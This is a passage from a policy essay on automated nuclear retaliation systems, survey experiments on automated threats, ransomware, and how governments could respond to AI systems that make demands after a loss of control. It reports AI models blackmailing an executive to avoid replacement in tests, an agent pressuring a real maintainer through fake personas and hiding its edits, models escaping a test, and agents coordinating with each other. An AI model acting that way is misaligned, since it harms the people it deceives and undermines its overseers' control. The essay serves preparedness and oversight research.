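The men who worked on the system also contradicted each other. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records a December 1992 interview with General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet missile forces. He said the system would launch all the remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, but stayed off except in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the sensor trigger, told the interviewers that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected the design on the advice of Korobushin himself, and that nobody ever built it. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic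 Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) notes that another general, Danilevich, also said the Soviets had stopped work on an automatic trigger because it was too dangerous and unreliable. Several others told the interviewers that the Soviets had deployed one for use in crises.

Surikov's version is more persuasive. He was in a position to know, and he had no obvious reason to lie about his superiors rejecting his work. His version also fits the accounts of officers in a bunker, since the command rockets would have been useful whether a sensor or a person launched them. Perimeter was therefore probably semi-automatic. What Russia has now is much less certain. Ryabikhin (2019), in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, reports that the commander of Russia's missile forces confirmed in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty, but that there is no official information about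 what it can do. He also reports an unconfirmed claim that it now uses artificial intelligence.

### A threat that nobody announced

In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, a doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because its owners have not yet told the world about it. The Soviet Union also kept its retaliation system, Perimeter, secret. The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Nicholas Thompson, who investigated the system for *Wired*. He gives habit and fear that the Americans would disable the system as reasons for the secrecy, but thinks the more interesting reason is that the Soviets built it "to deter themselves". Two of his Soviet sources, quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said that guaranteed retaliation would restrain any leader who wanted to launch early in a crisis.

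Delegating authority to officers can have the same effect. Perimeter gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, but their generals kept preparing for a quick launch. Korobushin said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected American launches, and Blair (2014) notes that the Soviets also adopted launch on warning.

Perimeter's history also shows how hard it would be to prove that such a system exists, because an observer who sees a missile take off cannot tell whether a person or a machine gave the order. When the Soviets tested Perimeter on 13 November 1984, the General Staff activated the radio station, which fired a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site, and the rocket relayed a launch order to a missile in Kazakhstan. American intelligence tracked both missiles, launched 40 minutes apart, but according to Blair the test seemed unremarkable.

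### The Estonia experiments

No state is known to have used an automated launch system to make a demand, so Schwartz and Horowitz asked people in Britain to imagine such a threat. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. President Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

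The experimenters then varied how Russia would carry out the threat. In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, he announced that Russia's AI systems would launch a nuclear weapon automatically if its early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, participants read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed the order. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the system was on.

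In the first study, in September 2023, 800 British citizens each read one version. Those who read the automated version rated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher on average. Of these readers, 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9 per cent of those who read the non-automated version. But support for crossing the line stayed between 42 and 47 per cent. Automation therefore seems to have strengthened opposition more than it changed the minds of supporters.

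Part of the effect might have come from the wording, since the automated version stated that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence, and the matching one about Putin, for a second study of about 1,060 citizens in February 2024. Participants still found the automated threat more believable. They were also less willing to cross the line when the threat was automated, but this difference was not statistically significant.

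The participants in the third study, in October 2024, were 117 members of the UK parliament. Because the sample was small, each member read both versions, in random order. They were about nine points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, although they put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 per cent in both cases.

| | 800 citizens | About 1,060 citizens | 117 members of parliament |
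|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher | About 39% either way |
| Willingness to cross the line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use even if NATO holds back | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Oddly, members of parliament became more willing to back down from a threat they found no more believable. One explanation they offer is that the members were less sure of their estimate for the automated system, partly because nobody can reason with a computer, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Another is that politicians could more easily explain to the public why they backed down if they could point to an unprecedented machine. The study's design may also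 have contributed, because someone who reads both versions can see exactly what has changed and may feel that their answer should change too. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research that supports the design despite this concern. Even so, nine points in a sample of 117 is only about ten people.

*Out of the Loop* also predicted that the automated threat would backfire on Russia by making citizens feel more threatened, more supportive of military spending and more opposed to nuclear disarmament than the non-automated threat would, but it found no significant difference. It did find these effects when it compared the automated threat with a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear weapons.

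Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" in a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026). The experiments give good reason to think some leaders would find automation tempting, but they cannot show how often it would work. The participants knew the system was real and running, which a government facing such a threat would probably not know.

The results on accidents also complicate the case for giving in. In the first study, automation raised the perceived chance of a nuclear strike by about 12 points if NATO crossed the line and by about 13 points if it did not. Conceding lowers a country's risk only by the difference between the risk of crossing the line and the risk of not crossing it, and on these averages automation left that difference almost unchanged. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the fear of accidents might still encourage the target to back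 down. Backing down for that reason would be sensible only if it led Russia to switch the system off.

### What the threatened leader has to find out

The leader first needs to know whether the system exists and is switched on. A state can easily claim to have automated a threat, and it has a reason to lie if the claim brings an advantage. It is also unlikely to show its source code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it. Schwartz and Horowitz think a claim is more believable from a leader who is losing a war, who does not trust his own military, or who has publicly staked his reputation on it. But they note that leaders dislike giving up personal control of important decisions. Intercepted messages or human sources might settle the question, though perhaps not before the deadline.

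Next, she needs to know whether the owner can switch the machine off. If he can, the threat still depends on his judgement, and she can negotiate with him, offer him a way out, or doubt that he will let the machine fire. If he cannot, the threat is more believable, but his promises are worth less because he cannot restrain the machine after she complies. An owner who wants a concession therefore needs a system that he cannot stop if she refuses but can stop if she agrees. That would be difficult to build and even harder to prove. The second study suggests that he may not have to, because citizens found the automated threat more believable even when nobody had told them that the computer would make the final decision.

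She also has to ask what could set the machine off by accident. RAND treats a false indication of attack by Dead Hand as one of three main routes to an unintended nuclear war. The trigger in the Estonia scenario would be much easier to set off by accident than Perimeter's, which required both nuclear explosions and dead communication lines, a combination that seldom occurs by chance. Air forces routinely deploy strike aircraft, so a system that reacted to this might fire because of an exercise, or because another NATO member had acted without consulting the government that conceded.

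The precise trigger also matters because she may be able to help her ally without setting it off. A program responds only to what it can detect and what its designers specified, so a machine that reacts only to missiles and strike aircraft will not react to sanctions, ammunition deliveries or, perhaps, ground troops. A human threatener could treat any of these as a violation. Relying on an enemy's public description of his own software would be dangerous, so this is worth trying only if her intelligence agencies have good independent evidence of how the system works.

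Finally, she has to consider whether a concession would invite more threats. The owner will still have the machine and could easily use it to make a second demand. Other states would also notice that the threat had worked. But some demands are hard to repeat. If the owner turned to automation because he was about to lose a war, a concession that ended the war might remove his reason for making another threat.

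### When is refusal better?

A small example shows how the answers fit together. Suppose that a nuclear strike would cost a government 1,000 on some scale of losses, and that abandoning its ally would cost 50. Let q be the chance of a strike if it refuses and a the chance of a strike even if it concedes. Its expected loss is 1,000q if it refuses and 50 + 1,000a if it concedes. Refusing is better when:

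q − a < 50 / 1,000

The government should therefore refuse unless conceding reduces the chance of a strike by more than five percentage points. The table applies this rule to four threats. The chances are invented, but the increases due to automation are about the size of those in the first study.

| Threat | Chance of a strike if it refuses | Chance of a strike if it concedes | Loss from refusing | Loss from conceding | Better choice |
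|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leader would decide | 4% | 1% | 40 | 60 | Refuse |
| Automated, with few accidents | 16% | 1% | 160 | 60 | Concede |
| Automated, with many accidents | 16% | 14% | 160 | 190 | Refuse |
| Automated, with few accidents, but conceding leads to further demands that cost 120 | 16% | 1% | 160 | 180 | Refuse |

Extortion works best with a reliable machine. An accident-prone machine frightens people more but gives them less reason to comply, because it may strike even if they do. The government's most valuable aim is then to have the machine switched off. If it could concede in exchange for a shutdown it could confirm, and the chance of a strike then fell to 1 per cent, its loss would drop from 190 to 60. It should insist that the shutdown come before the concession, or at least at the same time.

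Conceding can make sense even if the government is not certain that the machine exists. Suppose it does not know whether it faces the first or the second threat in the table. Refusing is then better only if the chance that the system is real and switched on is below one in six. This supports Schwartz and Horowitz's view that an automated threat can work without being fully believed, and it explains why states might bluff.

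The choice depends heavily on the size of the losses. If the government expects one strike to grow into a general nuclear war and puts that loss at 10,000, it should concede whenever doing so lowers the risk by more than half a percentage point. It would then concede even to the ordinary threat in the first row. But a government known to reason this way would receive such demands constantly, so the loss from conceding would be far more than 50. The members of parliament faced a similar difficulty. If one of them put the chance of a strike at 39 per cent and thought that backing down would remove it, crossing the line made sense only if abandoning Estonia would be at least 39 per cent as bad as the strike.

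Like the calculation about alarms, the example is most useful for showing which disagreements matter. Two ministers who both believe the machine is real may still disagree about whether it will fire if the government gives in, and they should discuss that before arguing about courage or reputation.

### Ransomware: ultimatums with real deadlines

Governments already receive ultimatums that software helps to carry out. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organisation's files, and often steal copies, then demand payment by a deadline for the key and for not publishing what they stole. In April 2022 a group called Conti attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry and other agencies and demanded $10 million, which the government refused to pay. In May a new president, Rodrigo Chaves, declared a national emergency, and Conti doubled its demand. The refusal did harm, since tax and customs systems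 were out of use for weeks, but the state survived and gave Conti no money for further attacks.

Britain has tried to settle the question before a demand arrives. In July 2025 the government announced that it intended to ban public bodies and operators of critical national infrastructure from paying ransoms, extending a rule that already covered central government departments. If a hospital cannot legally pay, criminals who want money have less reason to attack it or to make their threat automatic. But the ban deters them only if they believe it will be enforced. They may expect ministers to grant an exception once patients are in danger, and if ministers never do, patients may suffer.

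It is hard to establish whether refusing to pay deters later attacks. After Costa Rica refused to pay one gang, another hit its public health service at the end of May 2022, but nobody knows how many attacks would have followed a payment. Gangs that break into any poorly defended network may not check the owner's policy first. A single refusal also has little effect on an industry with many victims, while a ban on payments by thousands of organisations could noticeably reduce its income. A good test would compare attacks on similar organisations with and without a ban, and would need honest reports of payments, which victims often prefer to hide.

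Comparing ransomware with a nuclear ultimatum is useful mainly for reasoning about repeated demands. Ransomware gangs depend on future victims believing that payment works, so they have a commercial reason to keep their promises. The owner of an automated launch system may make only one demand, and so may lack that reason. Much of the damage from ransomware has also happened before the victim reads the message, and organisations with good backups can recover. A government that misjudges a nuclear threat and refuses the demand cannot reverse the destruction of a city.

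Criminal and nuclear threats differ most in how risky it is to commit in advance to refusing. Britain can accept that some criminals will attack despite its ban on ransom payments, because each failure is limited. If NATO made its response to an invasion automatic and Russia automated its nuclear threat, neither side could back down once an invasion began. A government facing nuclear threats should therefore make clear that it generally intends to resist, but keep the final decision open.

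### Does the United States need a "dead hand"?

Some American strategists think the best response to such dangers is for the United States to have its own machine. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in War on the Rocks that the country needed an automated system to ensure retaliation. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the reasoning, hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear-armed cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond to a first strike. An attacker might therefore destroy the command system before anyone could order retaliation, or rush the president into a bad decision. If retaliation were certain despite this, an attacker would have nothing to gain.

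The United States has no such system now. It once had rockets that could broadcast launch orders, much like Perimeter's, but The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* explains that a person had to decide to use them. The United States dealt with the same fear by delegating authority to people. Blair wrote in 1993 that American commanders had long held the power to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He called this the American version of the doomsday machine, "with less technical gadgetry", and wanted presidents to revoke that power.

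Lowther and McGiffin identify a real weakness. The United States has submarines that would survive a first strike, but their crews might never receive an order. More command posts, better communications and narrowly delegated authority would address this weakness without automation and leave people able to notice a mistake. Schwartz and Horowitz likewise recommend strengthening second-strike forces instead of automating them.

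Most other replies are that the system could fail. It would lack real training data, as warning software does, and if it used machine learning, its designers might not understand why it had classified an event as an attack. It could also act before anyone had time to correct it. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped out about a trillion dollars of stock-market value within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction of a city could not be reversed. An enemy might also hack the system, either to start a war or to prevent retaliation.

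These objections are stronger against some designs than others. A system that waited for several nuclear explosions on American soil and a complete loss of communications would be less likely to fire by mistake than one that reacted to radar and satellite warnings. It might be safer than launch on warning if having it led a president to wait when an alarm was uncertain. This is a reasonable argument for automation, but it depends on the president actually waiting, and the Soviet Union kept its quick-launch plans after building Perimeter.

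Automation would also add the least credibility where Lowther and McGiffin want to use it. Even scholars who doubt that nuclear threats can win concessions generally accept that such threats deter a major nuclear attack on the homeland, because everyone expects retaliation. A machine makes the most difference to threats that people would otherwise not believe, such as starting a nuclear war over Estonia. The United States would therefore accept the risk of an accident to reinforce an already believable threat, and its example would make it harder to object if another state used the same technology for extortion.

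Schwartz and Horowitz also propose that states announce in advance that they would sanction any country found building an automated launch system, and that nuclear powers sign a binding ban and write it into their own laws. They concede that a ban would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify, and sanctions would do little to deter a country already under heavy ones. Their most practical suggestion is that NATO rehearse its response to an automated threat. Such an exercise could establish in peacetime who would assess whether the system was real, which forms of help to an ally would not trigger it, and what proof of a shutdown NATO would accept. It would also have to include a case in which the other side's leader wants to stop the machine but cannot.

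## What if an AI system makes the demands itself?

An automated launch system has an owner who built it and switched it on, but if an AI system made a demand of its own after a loss of control, a government might have no owner to bargain with. The best-documented AI incidents of 2026 involved hacking, deception and pressure on individuals, and none is known to have included an ultimatum to a government. A government could have received such a threat and kept it secret, but officials have no public case to learn from, and they would be preparing for something that may never happen.

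### Blackmail in tests and pressure in the real world

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which AI models handled email for invented companies. A model would read that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless he dropped the plan. These threats resembled real ultimatums, but the experimenters had invented the people and deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement. The tests therefore show that models can resort to blackmail under such conditions, but are weak evidence of how often models would do it in ordinary work.

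The tests also leave the models' intent unclear. Claude made the threat much more often when it wrote that the situation was real than when it wrote that it was a test, which suggests it wasn't only playing along with a story. Anthropic has since reported that newer models make such threats far less often. Better training may explain this, but newer models are also better at recognising tests, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

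The closest real event happened in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In a routine cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks without supervision) had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The testers had left the internet connected and switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none.

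In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a real open-source software project unrelated to the test. It then used several invented people to press one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, to approve the code. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that one insisted the code was safe and another backed up the claim. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The agent deceived and pressured a real person, but this was not an ultimatum, because the published accounts describe no threat or deadline.

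### What the incident shows about intent

AISI concludes that the agent acted this way to complete its task, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but it behaved similarly in some runs with correct instructions. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Anthropic agrees that the model was not pursuing its own goals, but called the deception a severe form of dishonesty that it had never seen in internal tests. Anthropic has a commercial reason to prefer the milder explanation, but AISI reached it separately.

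It is harder to say whether the agent treated its targets as real people. It wrote that "GitHub is genuinely real", referring to the website that hosts the project, yet it seems to have concluded that the developers there were part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations for AISI. The model often attacked even in cases where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model never made the opposite mistake of arguing that a simulated target was real. If it had simply been confused, it should sometimes have done so.

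Anthropic replayed the incident with warnings inserted into the model's notes. According to Infobae, a warning before the attack began cut the model's chance of starting it from 83 to 13 per cent. (Business Standard gives a range of 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, so the 13 per cent figure is less certain.) Once the attack was under way, the model abandoned it in only 2 per cent of replays, and explicit evidence that the developers were real raised this to 5 per cent. AISI found that its own warnings did not reduce attacks. It had inserted them into a summary of what the model had already done, which may explain why its result resembles Anthropic's for attacks in progress.

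These results suggest that officials could not count on stopping such an agent by explaining the harm it was doing. Other models may not behave the same way, however. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as an outlier and reports that biased reasoning has declined across its production models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent failures in models from other companies.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

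AISI knew which agents it was running and could stop them, but a cabinet facing a large attack might not know whether an AI system, a foreign state or a criminal was responsible. RAND explored this problem in an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which it ran four times over two months beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 people played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*).

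In the first half, a cyberattack had struck self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks had occurred around the world, and the government could not say who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' motives. Because the agents did not communicate, the exercise tested how officials would respond to an attack rather than to a demand.

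The participants' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. The entries in the last column of the table are inferred from the responses they favoured.

| Suspected attacker | Favoured response | Likely cost if the suspicion is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and act first to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | A confrontation with a state whose help the United States needs |
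| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China | If China was responsible, it learns about the defence from inside the coalition |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks and stop the spread | If China was responsible, it gains time and access |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking Beijing for deep cooperation on network security. Waiting for better evidence was also difficult, because participants who were unsure whether more attacks would follow leaned towards aggressive responses. Fear of a second attack is likely to be strongest in the first hours, when officials know least about who carried out the first.

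Participants therefore looked for steps that would be worth taking whoever was responsible. They chose to strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and prepare plans to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Smith and colleagues call these "no-regret" options, but some would still do harm. Isolating a data centre cuts off every customer who depends on it, and China might mistake stronger military defences for preparations to attack. Officials could reduce that risk by telling Beijing what they were doing and why.

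The exercise cannot show what a real cabinet would do. Of the 50 participants, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations, and nine of the 12 people in one run were junior analysts. RAND also adjusted the scenario between runs. The results are more useful as a list of what a government would find it lacked in a crisis.

### What the participants lacked

In every run, participants wanted to shut down infected systems but did not know how. They had no detailed list of which infrastructure was most vulnerable. Companies own most of the relevant machines, and foreign manufacturers built some of them. Some participants wanted physical shutdown switches, because an attacker who controlled a machine's software might disable a software switch.

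They also lacked people who could quickly examine an AI model, trace its origin and work out whether it had acted by accident. Most of these experts work for private AI companies, which might be under suspicion if one of their models had caused the attack. A government that relied on the developer's account would need at least one outside team to check it.

Participants in one run noticed that the AI agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the committee might be unable to coordinate its response. Others wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, a back channel to China agreed in advance, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis. In the two runs where participants discussed public messages, they disagreed about whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines. Smashing a delivery robot might prevent an injury, but a crowd could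 also wreck equipment that engineers needed to end the crisis.

An exercise that the Institute for Security and Technology held in Washington in April 2025 exposed the same gap. Participants faced ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory, along with signs of foreign interference. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes one of them, Peter Huang, as saying there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies. He also doubted that anyone could write one that covered every scenario. A government could still prepare what most scenarios would require, such as working telephones and a list of people who can disconnect a data centre.

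### Who is on the other end?

Suppose the agents in RAND's scenario had sent the White House a message demanding access to three data centres by midnight and threatening to keep the power off otherwise. The president's advisers would first have to establish who sent it.

An AI system's signature on the demands would not prove that it sent them. A criminal could pose as an AI system to seem impossible to arrest or reason with. A state would have an even better reason to do so, since RAND's participants wanted to confront China if it was the attacker but cooperate with it if a rogue AI was. A false message from "the AI" could therefore lead a government to cooperate with its attacker. An AI system could also pose as a person or as several people, as Mythos 5 did.

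Officials can ask the sender to prove that it controls the grid, for example by restoring power to one town at a moment the officials choose. If the power returns, the sender probably controls the grid, but the test does not show whether a person is involved. A digital signature would show that later messages came from the same source, so a second extortionist could not pose as the first. The content of the demand is weak evidence of whether a person is involved. A demand for money or sanctions relief would suggest a human beneficiary, and a demand to cancel a model's replacement would suggest an AI system, but a careful criminal could easily make the second demand too.

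Finding the person behind a machine's demands matters because that person may be able to stop the machine. AISI ended its incident within about an hour of the first alert by halting the runs and isolating the computers, whereas the maintainer under pressure could only refuse. A government that receives a demand should therefore try to find whoever gave the system its task, even if told that nobody did.

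### Many copies and unknown aims

A bargain with a person binds that person, but an AI system may exist in many copies. Suppose 20 copies are running and each has a 95 per cent chance of keeping a promise. The chance that all 20 keep it is about 36 per cent if they behave independently, and 95 per cent if they behave identically. Officials would probably not know which case they faced, because copies of one model can receive different instructions and keep different notes.

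Copies can also cooperate without a leader. During AISI's evaluation, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, and instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them. An official who persuaded the first agent to stop would not have stopped the later ones.

A negotiator usually judges what a human opponent will accept by what that person has wanted before. An AI system may have little history to judge by, and its own account of its aims may be unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for its actions, and they warn that this could make such systems harder to monitor. The demand may be only a means of finishing a task that someone assigned to the system. In that case, cancelling or correcting the task could achieve more than meeting the demand, but officials would have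 to know what the task was.

### Holding an AI system to a promise

A ransomware gang needs a reputation for keeping its word, but an AI system outside anyone's control might not, and no court could punish the system for breaking an agreement.

The government would find it equally hard to make a believable promise. Once the danger had passed, it would have strong reasons to shut the system down, and a system that can plan could predict this. Gruetzemacher's incident-response framework, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), notes that systems that expect to be replaced soon might take significant risks. A promise of leniency gives a system little reason to cooperate if it expects the government to destroy it whatever it does.

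Any exchange would therefore have to work without trust. The two sides could trade in small steps that each can check. For example, the system could release one power station, and engineers could physically disconnect the station from outside networks before officials give anything in return. This could work for things the system can't take back, but not for stolen information, because nobody can confirm that every copy has been deleted.

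### The case for refusing any concession

Whether to concede generally depends on how far a concession would reduce the danger, but conceding to an AI system might increase it. A system that receives computing power or network access may become harder to stop. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2025) warns that highly advanced systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting these resources.

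Even a delay can be a large concession. Gruetzemacher describes a short period in which a capable system has escaped its developers but still depends on computers that authorities can identify. A government that agreed to wait until morning might miss its only chance to stop the system by disconnecting a single data centre.

Yielding would also encourage imitation. If one city gave in to a demand signed by an AI system, criminals would sign their own demands the same way. Other copies of the system might find a record that the demand had worked and try the same thing, much as AISI's agents found their predecessors' instructions.

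Gruetzemacher expects preparation to deter some systems from attempting to take control, because they would see that governments could contain them and were willing to accept the consequences of doing so. This is plausible for a system that plans ahead and weighs its own survival. But no one has shown that such deterrence works, and the experiments with Mythos 5 do not test it, because the warnings given to the model were about harm to other people, not consequences for itself.

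These are good reasons to refuse any demand that would give the system more resources, authority or time to spread, but they are weaker against other demands. Suppose a system disrupting a hospital demands only that its developer not delete a stored copy of it. Keeping that copy on a disconnected drive is easy and leaves the government free to have it deleted later. Risking patients' lives to avoid this concession would be hard to defend, provided the system really controls the hospital's equipment and gives up that control first.

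### The case for talking

A government can talk to the system without conceding anything. The replies may show how quickly the system responds, which networks it can see and whether its claims are true. An official could mention a false detail on one channel and see whether it reappears in a demand, which would suggest that the sender was reading that channel. Long delays at night might point to a human author, although software can imitate those.

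Talking can also give the government time to start hospital generators, move people away from a chemical plant or find the computers running the system. The delay is worthwhile only if it helps the government more than the AI system. An hour helps the government if engineers are disconnecting machines, but it helps the system more if copies are still spreading. The government should therefore continue containment during the conversation, even if the system demands a halt. Engineers should postpone a step only if it seems likely to trigger the threatened harm immediately and can safely wait.

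The main danger is that the system will persuade the people dealing with it. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems were more persuasive than even elite debaters. The people who exchange messages with the system should therefore have no power to grant its demands. They can give the president a short written summary of each important claim and the result of checking it. A second team that has not read the conversation could then look for concessions that the first team had begun to treat as reasonable.

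RAND's participants wanted a better understanding of a rogue system's motives and "psychology" so that they could communicate with it. Researchers could begin before any crisis by studying how models respond to offers, warnings and corrected instructions at different stages of a task. In an early example, replays of Mythos 5 suggest that a warning may work much better before the model commits to a course of action than afterwards.

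A sensible default is to talk to the system while containing it, and to refuse concessions that would make containment harder. Officials should need explicit approval to depart from this default, because they will be most tempted to do so when the deadline is close and the evidence is poor.

### What the published plans cover

Several researchers have proposed ways to prepare for a loss of control. Their plans deal with different stages of the problem, so a government would need parts of each.

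*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on how the American government would learn of an emergency and organise itself. It recommends regular interviews with AI companies' employees, a hotline staffed by specialists, and resident inspectors inside the companies, as in nuclear safety. A dedicated unit would coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. The paper also calls for drills, agreed triggers for emergency plans and a clearer division of responsibility between agencies. These measures would have helped RAND's participants most in the first half of their exercise, when they were trying to find out what had happened.

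Stix and colleagues focus on prevention. They distinguish "deviation", which causes limited harm and is fairly easy to contain, from "bounded" loss of control, which causes great damage but can still be contained, and "strict" loss of control, which means human extinction. To prevent the worse outcomes, they would review where a system is used, which resources it can reach and what it has permission to do. A power grid operator, for example, would ask whether a forecasting model needs any connection to the switches. The AISI incident supports this approach, since the agent could not have contacted the maintainer without open internet access.

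They also argue that society is highly unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever, because ordinary malfunctions could cause one even if researchers solved the problem of making AI systems follow human intentions. The argument is theoretical, and they do not estimate the probability of any particular scenario. It supports keeping emergency plans ready but is little help in deciding how much to spend on them this year.

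*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a 0-to-5 warning scale based on seven indicators, including deception, manipulation and attempts to obtain unauthorised resources. The AISI incident is hard to place on this scale. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled evaluations, where the incident began. Level 4 includes cases with three or more indicators at once and evidence of strategic concealment, and the agent's conduct arguably met both conditions. A government using the scale would need a rule for tests that affect real people, or two agencies could reasonably report very different levels for the same event.

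Gruetzemacher's framework applies once an AI system is outside human control. He sorts measures by severity and recommends different responses for accidental and adversarial cases. If interacting AI systems are causing damage that isn't the goal of any of them, automatic circuit-breakers should separate them, as stock exchanges halt trading during a crash. If a system is working against human control, officials should escalate deliberately and keep each restriction in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift.

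| Class | Measures against an adversarial system | Scale of disruption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | At most a single data centre |
| 1 | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international coordination | Significant restrictions on infrastructure |
| 2 | Shutdown of power and industrial production | Catastrophic, and justified only to prevent something worse |

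Even after containment, hidden copies of the system might restart when officials restore the network. Gruetzemacher therefore adds a second stage, in which experts find and remove the system before anyone lifts the restrictions. If the experts cannot be sure they have removed it, leaders would have to choose between prolonging the shutdown and risking a return of the crisis.

Officials might struggle to apply Gruetzemacher's main distinction. Mythos 5 was trying to complete an assigned task, and AISI found no attempt to break out of the test environment. But to the maintainer it would have looked like an adversary, because it changed its tactics when people resisted. Gruetzemacher also leaves detection and verification out of his framework, although RAND's participants needed both before they could choose a response. A government that adopted his measures would still need a reporting system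 like Wasil and colleagues' to know when to use them.

### Who may order a shutdown?

The fastest lawful order to stop the system will usually come from its owner. A company can switch off its own model, and a data-centre operator can normally disconnect a customer under their contract. A government needs its own legal power to act if the owner refuses, cannot be reached or has lost control of the system.

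In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 allows the president to close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Congress wrote this for telephones and telegraphs, and it is unclear whether a court would apply it to a modern data centre. The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, mainly helps the government obtain goods and services, so it is a doubtful basis for shutting down a data centre.

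In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and another Anthropic model, citing national security, and the company had to suspend access. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month. This shows that officials can act quickly against a company that obeys. But export controls restrict whom a company may supply, and they would not stop a copy running on somebody else's computers without the company's knowledge.

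Other governments have broader powers that would raise similar difficulties. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations in a serious emergency, and these could probably include an order to disconnect a data centre. Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But withdrawing a model from the market is slower than switching off a machine, and may not affect copies people have already downloaded.

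American legislators have proposed a more direct power, an AI "kill switch" for the government. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a supposedly isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Thubron reports that the attack led to the bipartisan kill switch bill. Such a law could settle who may order a shutdown, but it would not create the technical means to carry it out. It would also need safeguards, since a president could otherwise invoke a vague AI emergency to silence a company or website he disliked. A short time limit and rapid court review would reduce that danger without delaying the first order.

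Domestic law would not apply to a data centre abroad. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that containing a widely distributed system would require either international cooperation or violations of other countries' sovereignty. The United States could only ask for a data centre in another country to be disconnected, and attacking it could start a second crisis.

Governments can settle much of this before a crisis. They can identify the official with final authority to order a shutdown, the legal power she would use, and an engineer at each major data centre who can carry out the order at any hour. The engineer also needs a way to confirm that the order is genuine, because an AI system or a criminal could forge one.

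### What a shutdown would cost

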